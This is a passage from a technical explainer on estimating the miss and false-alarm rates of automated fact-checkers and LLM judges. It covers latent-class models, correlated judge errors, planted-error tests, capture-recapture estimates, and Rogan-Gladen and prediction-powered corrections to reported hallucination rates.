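When false claims are rare, the corrected recall is very sensitive to *a*, the share of true claims that the key mislabels. If the developer believes *a* is 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected recall is 89%. At 2% it is 101%, which is impossible. In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the method worked well when the test's mistakes were independent of the reference's, but could give impossible values at base rates below 10% or above 90%. It failed when the test and the reference tended to be wrong on the same cases. In the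 running example with shared mistakes, the method gives a recall of 109%, so an impossible value can be a warning that the mistakes are not independent.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simpler correction for keys written by a model. If a checker agrees with the model's labels 95% of the time, and those labels agree with human ones 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy against the human labels is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. This correction also assumes that the two rates of agreement are independent. Without that assumption, the accuracy for labels with two possible values could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so the correction gives nearly the lowest figure possible. It also treats the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration of a model judge to imperfect human labels, again assuming that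 the human and the judge err independently.

### Estimating error rates without a trusted key

*Latent-class models* estimate the error rates of several judges at once without assuming that any one of them is always right. "Latent" refers to the true label, which nobody observes. The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, often starts from the majority verdict on each claim. It estimates each judge's miss and false-alarm rates against those verdicts, then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false, giving reliable judges more weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

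Suppose the method estimates that 5% of claims are false and that each of three judges has the same error rates as the working checker. If only one judge flags a claim, the claim has a 4% chance of being false. The chance is 81% if two judges flag it and 99.8% if all three do.

Counting the unknowns shows why this can work. Three judges who either flag or accept can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the shares of these patterns supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each judge. Two judges supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter's solution, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, is to apply both tests to two populations with different base rates. That gives six numbers for six unknowns. The share of claims that both judges flag in a population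 with base rate p, for instance, is:

recall₁ × recall₂ × p + false-alarm rate₁ × false-alarm rate₂ × (1 − p)

The Hui-Walter method assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful for a checker that reads news in one and medical claims in the other. Latent-class models also need an assumption to determine which class is "true" and which is "false", because swapping the two labels throughout produces the same pattern of verdicts. They usually assume that the judges do better than chance.

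Both methods multiply the judges' probabilities, which is valid only if the judges' mistakes are independent given the true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes this independence as implausible for language models, which share training data, designs and prompts.

### What happens when the judges err together

If judges share mistakes, a latent-class model that assumes independent errors treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and can underestimate the accuracy of a better judge who disagrees. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports a simulation in which several blood tests tended to err together on infected patients. The stronger that tendency was, the more the model underestimated the specificity of a different test, bacterial culture. If two related checkers share mistakes,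 such a model could likewise underestimate the accuracy of a careful human reviewer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of language models supplies. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the key was the majority vote of 100 people on each item. The usual formula for the number of effective votes is:

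effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, lower than the 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote, scoring 89.5% against 88.7%.

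Ambiguity explains some of these errors, since the human reviewers disagreed on many of the items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the reviewers agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether each of 250 answers was correct, ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

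They then fitted a latent-class model that assumed independence, and compared its estimates with human labels they hadn't used in the fitting. The latent-class model underestimated the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the miss rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. This happened because a language model usually gave the same verdict all ten times, whether right or wrong. Independent judges would agree that consistently only if they almost never made mistakes, so the estimated error rates were close to zero.

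Zhang and Martinez's own version adds a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements. On the balanced data, its 95% intervals for the miss rate contained the human-label value 90% of the time. But those intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, which is too wide for most decisions about a checker. The method also generally needs at least five judgements per item, and it can't recover the error rates if a model always repeats its first judgement of an item.

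For judges with a *J* of about 0.16, human labels on 5% of the items (five to seven answers) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 to 3 percentage points. The researchers had chosen those items to match the real mix of right and wrong answers, so a random sample would probably help less. Even with half the items labelled, the method was no better at identifying which of the remaining answers were wrong.

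## Estimating how many errors a checker missed

Reviewers often read only the claims that a checker flagged, because there are far fewer of them. In the running example, they would read 78 claims instead of 1,000 and find that 40 are false, so the precision of the flags is 51%. They would find the same precision if the checker had missed 200 errors instead of 10, because the miss rate depends on the 922 claims that the checker accepted, which the reviewers have not read.

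Developers can estimate the number of missed errors by reading some of the accepted claims, by planting errors of their own, or by comparing the errors that two checkers find.

### Reading a sample of accepted claims

The most direct method is to draw accepted claims at random and have a reviewer judge them without seeing the checker's verdicts. Then:

missed errors ≈ accepted claims × (errors in the sample ÷ claims in the sample)

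miss rate ≈ missed errors ÷ (missed errors + caught errors)

Reviewing the flags gives the number of caught errors. In the running example, 10 of the 922 accepted claims are false, so a sample of 100 contains about one error on average. If the reviewer finds exactly one, the estimate is about 9 missed errors and a miss rate of 19%, close to the real 20%. But the 95% interval for one error in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which corresponds to between 1 and 50 missed errors and a miss rate between 2% and 56%.

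The sample also has a 32% chance of containing no errors, which would give an estimated miss rate of zero. Even if the checker had missed 25 errors, a miss rate of 38%, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. A sample of 500 would contain about five errors, but reading all 922 claims wouldn't be much more work.

The estimate also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who overlooks half of the errors in the sample will halve the estimated number of missed errors, and one who trusts the same misleading web page as the checker will accept the same false claim. Reviewers who know that the checker has already passed every claim may read less carefully, so it probably helps to mix some flagged claims into the sample.

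### Planting errors

A developer can avoid the problem of rare errors by adding more. They change some true claims into false ones, run the checker, and count how many of the changes it catches:

miss rate ≈ planted errors that the checker accepts ÷ all planted errors

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) applies this method to a checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI research, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 lists possible mistakes, and a second removes those it classifies as unfounded.

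The team measured precision and recall on different papers. For precision, they drew 60 published papers at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They reviewed all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). For recall, they took five papers that team members had co-written and made three altered copies of each, with six planted mistakes per copy. The checker read each copy three times and found 60.0% of the 90 planted mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

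The 60% is based on 90 planted mistakes, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because all 90 mistakes come from five papers. The 83.2% may not hold for papers without a serious flag.

Recall also depends on which kinds of error the developer plants. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, suggests weighting each kind by how often it occurs naturally. This would change little for Bianchi and colleagues' checker, whose recall would be about 62% if the planted mistakes had the same mix of categories as its flags on 2,500 published papers. But that mix can't include kinds of mistake that the checker never flags. In the 100-error test, every system did poorly on omissions, and seven errors were missed by all of them.

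### Are planted errors easier to find?

Someone who plants an error usually changes one detail in an otherwise correct text, so the change may clash with the sentences around it. A natural error seemed plausible to the writer, and the surrounding text often fits it. Developers also tend to plant the kinds of error they have already thought of, which may be the kinds they built the checker to catch.

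Three comparisons give mixed results:

| Checker and material | Planted errors missed | Natural errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, hardware designs | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Automatic score, answers from a database | 0% to 30%, depending on the kind | 56.3% |
| GPT-5, faults in data processing | 57% | 30% |
| gpt-5-mini, faults in data processing | 81% | 55% |
| gpt-4o-mini, faults in data processing | 89% | 90% |

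The first row is the cleanest comparison. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review two faulty versions of each of 42 hardware designs. One version contained a bug that a language model had made while writing the design, and the other contained a single planted change. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones.

The gap in the second row is larger but harder to interpret. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits a score used to decide whether to withhold a language model's answer to a question about a database. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, all from the list of failures the score's designers had in mind, and the score withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers. But it had already withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the errors were planted, so it caught some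 of them by chance. On natural answers it withheld 43.7% of the wrong ones and 35.7% of the right ones, a *J* of only 0.08. A developer who tested the score only on planted errors would have thought it worked well.

The last three rows show the opposite pattern. In *DataTrace* (2026), two of three models located the cause of natural faults more often than the cause of planted ones. But there were only ten natural incidents, and nearly all of them involved faulty logic, while the planted faults were more varied. The bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT were also harder for people to spot than natural ones. Planted errors are therefore not always easier to find, but there is no good reason to assume that they are equally hard.

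Careful planting may narrow the gap. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of experience couldn't reliably tell bugs planted by a language model from natural ones. But a checker may still find one kind easier to catch than the other. Testing the checker on natural errors that people had found without its help would be more convincing.

### Real errors that count as false alarms

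The text in which a developer plants errors usually contains natural errors already. If the developer scores the checker only against the list of planted errors, every natural error it finds counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a developer plants 20 errors in the running example by altering true claims. The checker catches 16 of them, along with the same 40 natural errors as before, and wrongly flags about 37 true claims. Its real precision is 56 out of 93, or 60%. If the developer counts only the planted errors as correct catches, the measured precision is 16 out of 93, or 17%.

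*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) scored reviews in this way, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. It tested ten review setups, which differed in the reviewing model and in what that model could see. Their average precision ranged from 21% to 35%. Song notes that a correct report of a defect that was there before the planting counts as a false alarm, and nobody checked by hand how many of these there were. The low precision is therefore weak evidence of how often the reviewers were wrong. This scoring can also distort comparisons between reviewers, because a reviewer that finds more of the original errors gets a lower score.

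A list of natural errors causes the same problem if it is incomplete. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to find bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. In the main tests, at most 8.1% of an agent's findings were on the list. Yet a panel of models judged about 85% of a sample of findings to be real, and a human grader mostly agreed, so most of the real bugs the agents found were missing from the list.

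The remedy is to use planted errors only for recall and to have people review the other flags. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, recommend separate records for the planted errors, the checker's output, the reviewers' decisions and any errors that the reviewers add. They describe a project on synthetic Japanese care notes in which the scoring software could treat the list of planted errors as a checker's output. Reviewers had confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 of their own. From these counts the software would calculate a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.22, although the records contained no checker output. The nine rejections also show that a planted "error" may not be one.

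### Counting the overlap between two checkers

The third method comes from ecology and needs neither planted errors nor a sample of accepted claims. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to Petersen's 1896 estimates of fish numbers and Lincoln's 1930 estimates of waterfowl numbers. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch carry marks. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same calculation for two inspectors who look for defects.

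Suppose reviewers have removed the false alarms from two checkers' flags. Checker A found 40 real errors and checker B found 30, with 24 in common. So A found 24 of B's 30 errors, or 80%. If A is just as good at finding the errors that B missed, then its 40 errors are 80% of the total, and the total is 50. In general:

total errors ≈ (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

The two checkers found 46 different errors between them (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain. A's estimated miss rate is 20% and B's is 40%. The result is sensitive to chance, since an overlap of 22 instead of 24 would raise the estimated total from 50 to 55.

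The calculation assumes that checker A is equally likely to find an error whether or not checker B found it. In practice, some errors are easier for any checker to find, and checkers that rely on similar models or the same web pages tend to miss the same errors. A and B then find more errors in common than the calculation assumes, so the estimate is too low. The table shows this for 50 real errors, of which A still finds 40 and B 30.

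| Errors both found | Estimated total | A's estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (independent) | 50 | 20% |
| 27 | 44 | 10% |
| 30 (A found everything that B did) | 40 | 0% |

In the last row, the checkers agree so well that A appears to have missed nothing, although it missed ten errors. If each checker instead tended to catch the errors the other missed, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

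Song's data can be used to test the formula because the number of planted errors is known. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula estimates a total of 102 errors, but there were 150. It implies that both models missed about 17 errors, when they actually missed 65.

The formula did better in a small test on 12 news articles, in which the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had documented 43 errors. Over three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 33 of them and Claude found 24, with 20 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 40. Both models missed six of the documented errors, but the formula implies only about three.

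With more than two runs, a developer can use the errors that turn up only once or twice. *STADS* (2018), on software testing, gives a formula by Chao for the minimum total:

minimum total ≈ errors found + (errors found in exactly one run)² ÷ (2 × errors found in exactly two runs)

If ten runs find 40 errors, 8 of them in only one run and 4 in exactly two, the total is probably at least 48. When many errors are found in only one run, more runs would probably find errors that the earlier ones missed.

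Repeating the same model doesn't remove its blind spots, however. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, ten times and compared nine of those runs with the findings of other models. Another model found a bug on the maintainers' list 87% of the time when all nine runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. If the chance of finding a bug had depended only on its type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. An estimate that assumed every finding was equally likely to be reported put the total at 7,577, when the agents had already reported 7,472. Paina and colleagues' own statistical model instead describes a core of findings that recur often and an unlimited number of rare ones.

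### Two ways of measuring misses in one medical study

Masimov and colleagues combined an audit of flags with repeated runs and a blind sample. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims in its answers. Running each of four search setups three times produced 1,920 checked answers. Of the 606 flags on first drafts, 45% to 51% identified real errors, depending on the setup. The 284 correct flags included many repeats and covered 59 different errors.

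A single run of one setup found 36% to 41% of these 59 errors on average, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors that a setup caught turned up in all three of its runs. Repeating runs was therefore an easy way to catch more errors, though it also adds false alarms. Each run apparently started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors it "missed" may not have been in that answer.

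The 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged. An error that every run accepted isn't in the denominator, so recall among all errors could be lower. The four setups together caught all 59, but this means little for the same reason. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes the same limit in a search for relevant research, where a paper that every screening method rejected could not enter the list of 316 relevant papers.

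The blind sample was meant to cover this gap. The researchers drew 300 claims that the checker had labelled as supported, and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. It disputed 11. A practising internist then read all 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289 without seeing any verdicts. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, and two of the others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives:

(11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) + (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) = 3.2%

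Without the weights the result would be 5%, because the sample contains a deliberately high share of disputed claims. All five wrong answers were close to correct. Two, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The estimate relies on one expert's judgement and excludes claims that the checker labelled unverifiable, although the system accepts those too.

The 3.2% and the recall figures don't conflict, because they have different denominators. The 3.2% is a share of accepted claims, most of which are true, while the recall figures are shares of known errors and imply that a single run misses 59% to 64% of them. Combining the projected 452 missed errors with the 284 caught ones gives a miss rate of about 61% of all errors, with a wide interval from 25% to 77%. This may be close to the 59% to 64% only by coincidence, because only the blind sample can include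 errors that no run flagged.

The system also rewrote flagged claims, up to three times per answer. This fixed 38 of the 59 errors, but the final answers still contained 49 real errors that the checker flagged, 17 of which (35%) the rewriting had introduced. The checker had wrongly flagged 75 different claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained real errors, but that figure counts only errors the checker still flagged at the end. The blind sample suggests the checker had also accepted about one wrong claim for every four answers, and the model was instructed to leave accepted claims alone when rewriting. The share of final answers with at least one error is therefore probably much higher than 1.7%.

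## Correcting a reported error rate for the checker's mistakes

A developer who knows a checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate can calculate the true error rate from the reported one. But when errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure precisely enough.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The reported rate combines caught errors and false alarms:

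reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The right-hand side equals the false-alarm rate plus the true rate times J. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ J

In the running example, the formula gives (0.078 − 0.04) ÷ 0.76 = 0.05, the real error rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

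The uncorrected rate is right at only one base rate, where misses and false alarms cancel out. For the working checker, this happens when 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20), or 16.7%, of claims are false. The uncorrected rate is too high when the base rate is lower than this and too low when it is higher.

A checker that makes many mistakes can still report a nearly correct error rate if its false alarms and misses roughly cancel. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a language model to judge whether titles recommended by other models existed in a catalogue. Compared with 201 human labels, the checker raised 16 false alarms and missed 8 errors, so it overstated the error rate by only 4 percentage points. Ravikumar recommends choosing a checker for such audits by its net bias instead of its F1. That makes sense if errors are about as common in the audited material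 as in the labelled sample, but at a different base rate the mistakes may no longer cancel.

### Why false alarms matter most when errors are rare

Suppose the developer estimated the 4% false-alarm rate from 200 true claims, of which the checker flagged eight. The 95% range for the false-alarm rate is about 1.3% to 6.7%. Even if the developer knows the miss rate exactly, the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 8.3% (if the false-alarm rate is 1.3%) down to 1.5% (if it is 6.7%).

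Uncertainty about the miss rate affects the corrected error rate much less than uncertainty about the false-alarm rate does. If the developer estimated the miss rate from only 50 false claims, its range would be about 9% to 31%, but the corrected error rate would only vary from 4.4% to 5.9%. The effect is smaller because raising the miss rate by one percentage point removes only half a flag among the 50 false claims, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 9.5 flags among the 950 true ones.

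Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that combines all the sources of uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of these three terms, divided by J²:

- reported rate × (1 − reported rate) ÷ claims checked
- (1 − true rate)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ true claims labelled
- true rate² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ false claims labelled

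With 1,000 claims checked and 200 true and 50 false claims labelled, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 9.1%. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, and uncertainty in the miss rate for 3%. Checking a million claims would narrow the interval only to about 1.5% to 8.5%, because it wouldn't improve the estimates of the checker's own error rates.

Labels on true claims are therefore more useful here. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten true and ten false claims, then dividing the remaining labels according to the checker's apparent error rates. In the running example, their rule assigns about five labels in six to true claims.

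In the simulations, the checker missed 30% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of right ones. With 1,000 answers checked and 200 labelled, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the uncorrected rate almost never did, except where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

False alarms matter even more when errors are very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, using a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content gives an estimate of about 0.19%, nearly double the true share. Without the false alarms, missing 10% of violations would only lower the estimate to 0.09%.

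Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is about half the reported rate, so the figure would need correcting under Pinterest's rule. Dobi and colleagues also treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and sent the most influential ones to experts.

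The corrected rate is negative whenever the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds the reported rate. If the developer happened to flag 17 of 200 true claims in the calibration sample, the estimate would be 8.5% and the corrected rate would be negative. Ravikumar got negative rates for three of four models recommending films, and attributes them to having only three labelled titles that were really missing from the catalogue. The published figures suggest that the false-alarm estimate was the cause instead. They imply that the checker wrongly flagged one of only 40 titles that did exist. That one mistake put the estimated false-alarm rate at 2.5%, above the three models' reported rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%.

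Setting a negative estimate to zero makes it look more sensible but doesn't show that the writer made no errors. The interval is more informative because its upper end shows how high the error rate could still be.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method estimates the checker's overall bias without separating misses from false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. Reviewers label a random sample of the writer's claims, and the developer subtracts the checker's average bias on that sample from its rate on the full set:

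corrected rate = checker's rate on all claims − (checker's rate on the sample − reviewers' rate on the sample)

Suppose the checker flags 7.8% of a very large set of claims. Reviewers label 250 of them and find 14 false, or 5.6%, while the checker flags 21 of the same 250, or 8.4%. The checker's observed bias is therefore 2.8 percentage points, and subtracting that from 7.8% gives a corrected rate of 5.0%.

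A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the checker gets:

corrected rate = reviewers' rate on the sample + weight × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the reviewers' labels. The best weight depends on how closely the checker's verdicts match the truth. For the working checker it is about 0.5, which gives a corrected rate of 5.3% in this example. For a useless checker it is near 0, so the estimate relies mostly on the reviewers' labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such fallback. It divides by J, so a small J amplifies every error in its inputs.

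### Which method needs fewer labels?

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method when reviewers label a random sample. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running example, assuming the checker has read a very large number of claims. The margins are approximate because 250 claims would contain only about 12 false ones.

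| Method | 95% margin with 250 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels only | ±2.7 points | 1,800 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.4 points | 3,000 |
| PPI | ±2.7 points | 1,800 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±2.1 points | 1,100 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the checker because it uses the reviewers' labels only to estimate the checker's two error rates, not to estimate the share of false claims directly from a random sample. Ordinary PPI does only slightly better than ignoring the checker. The working checker misjudges 48 of every 1,000 claims, nearly as many as the 50 that are false, so its disagreements with the reviewers vary about as much as the reviewers' labels do.

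Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human labels alone can be the better choice. If the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, their formula implies that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs a J above about 0.71 to beat human labels when half the answers are wrong, and above about 0.92 when 5% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

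Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan-Gladen intervals are wider than PPI intervals in large samples unless the checker is perfect. They also simulated datasets of 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time:

| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Noticeable with few labels | Near zero | Near zero |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | Often too high, because the intervals are too wide | About right | About right |
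| Interval width | About 10 times that of PPI++ for the weakest judges | Wider than PPI++ | Narrowest, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI |

They found the same order on real Chatbot Arena votes, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the gap between the methods would be smaller for a good fact-checker. The simulations did not test base rates below 10%, but the calculation for the running example suggests that PPI++ keeps its advantage at 5%.

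PPI++ is therefore the better default when reviewers can sample a single writer's claims at random. The case for Rogan-Gladen is strongest when the labels come from a source other than such a sample.

### Can one model's calibration serve for another?

A *calibration set* here is a collection of labelled claims used to measure the checker's mistakes. Labelling a new set for every model is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse an old one.

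Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen makes this possible because it requires only the miss and false-alarm rates to stay the same, whereas PPI also requires the same base rate. Suppose the developer calibrates the working checker on an older model that gets 20% of claims wrong. The checker flags 19.2% of that model's claims, a bias of −0.8 points. Correcting for this bias with PPI raises the newer model's reported rate from 7.8% to 8.6%, further from the true rate of 5%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 5%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen also remained unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different shares of right answers, while PPI did not.

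Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects that a judge's error rates often depend on whose answers it is judging. If the working checker wrongly flags 6% of another writer's true claims instead of 4%, and that writer also gets 5% of claims wrong, the reported rate is 9.7%. Correcting it with the old calibration gives 7.5%, so the second writer looks 50% worse than the first even though they are equally accurate.

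Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
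| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the calibration made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated that model's lead, and the PPI++ interval also excluded the true value. With a J this close to zero, none of the methods was reliable.

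Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't share the calibration. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for both judges included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. The test also requires some labels for every model, so sharing the calibration saves less labeling.

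Lee and colleagues are right about a change in base rate alone, but a better writer usually makes different mistakes as well as fewer. In the earlier example, where the writer learns to avoid the errors its checker catches, 14 false claims per 1,000 remain and the checker misses 10 of them. The true error rate is 1.4%, but the checker reports about 4.3%, and Rogan-Gladen with the checker's original error rates gives 0.5%. PPI with the original bias happens to give 1.5%, because the writer's improvement left the number of missed errors unchanged and barely changed the number of false alarms. Neither method is safe to reuse without checking what has changed, most dependably with fresh labels on the new writer's claims.

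### When the reported rate is zero

A reported error rate close to zero may mean that the writer makes few errors or that the checker catches few. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from June 2026, involving an automated agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to stop faulty conversations, and people also read the transcripts.

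In one batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, such as items added to the cart by mistake, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In another batch, the gate flagged none of the 100 conversations, while an analyst found 23 separate defects. The pooled estimate across batches was that the gate caught about 18% of recurring problems, which is the source of the "one in five" in the title.

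The gate reported none of the 23 defects in the second batch, so the Rogan-Gladen formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from zero and can give zero or a negative number, but never a positive error rate. When the gate does report something, the correction can be large. If a gate catches 20% of defects and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. If its false-alarm rate is 5% instead, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 33%.

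Zhang and colleagues present these multiples only as illustrations. They never measured the false-alarm rate. Their 18–22% is the share of recurring problems caught, but the formula requires the share of individual faulty turns caught. The data come from one system and one brand, and the test conversations deliberately included many situations the gate handled badly. One analyst labeled the batch with 23 defects.

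Another finding changes what the headline result means. The gate included a language-model judge that scored each conversation, but the scores didn't affect whether a conversation passed. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. The judge had no category for errors in the cart or in confirming an order, so it filed nearly all of those notes under "brand voice". The study is therefore good evidence that a reported zero from an untested system can be meaningless, but weak evidence that language models can't detect such defects. For these defects the gate's J was effectively zero, and the formula is undefined when J is zero.

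A reported error rate of zero is informative when independent tests have shown that the checker catches most false claims. If a checker known to catch 80% of false claims flagged none of 1,000 independent claims, the true error rate would probably be below 0.4%.

### What laboratories publish

Leading laboratories use model graders to produce some of the hallucination rates in their *system cards*, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 is an early example that compares the grader with people, with the 75% agreement described earlier. In the card's headline results, the share of claims with errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT use was 26% lower in relative terms for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for OpenAI's o3. The card does not describe any correction for the grader's mistakes.

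The 75% agreement figure can't be used to correct the error rate, because a correction requires separate miss and false-alarm rates and this figure combines them. OpenAI also found that the grader was often right when it disagreed with people, which is a reason not to treat the people's labels as the truth. An expert review of a random sample of claims, with disagreements resolved, would have given both rates.

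Relative reductions are less sensitive than absolute error rates to the checker's mistakes, but they are still affected. If the working checker compares a model that gets 10% of claims wrong with one that gets 5% wrong, it reports error rates of 11.6% and 7.8%, an apparent reduction of 33% when the real one is 50%. Uncorrected figures can therefore understate progress when the checker has the same error rates on both models. If the checker is more likely to miss the newer model's errors, uncorrected figures can overstate progress.

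Later reported rates were low enough for false alarms to matter a lot. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the share of incorrect claims at 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, again using a grader with web access. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.8% of true claims would report 0.8% for a model that made no errors. The real rate could also be higher than 0.8% if the grader missed many errors. Without both of the grader's error rates, readers can't tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

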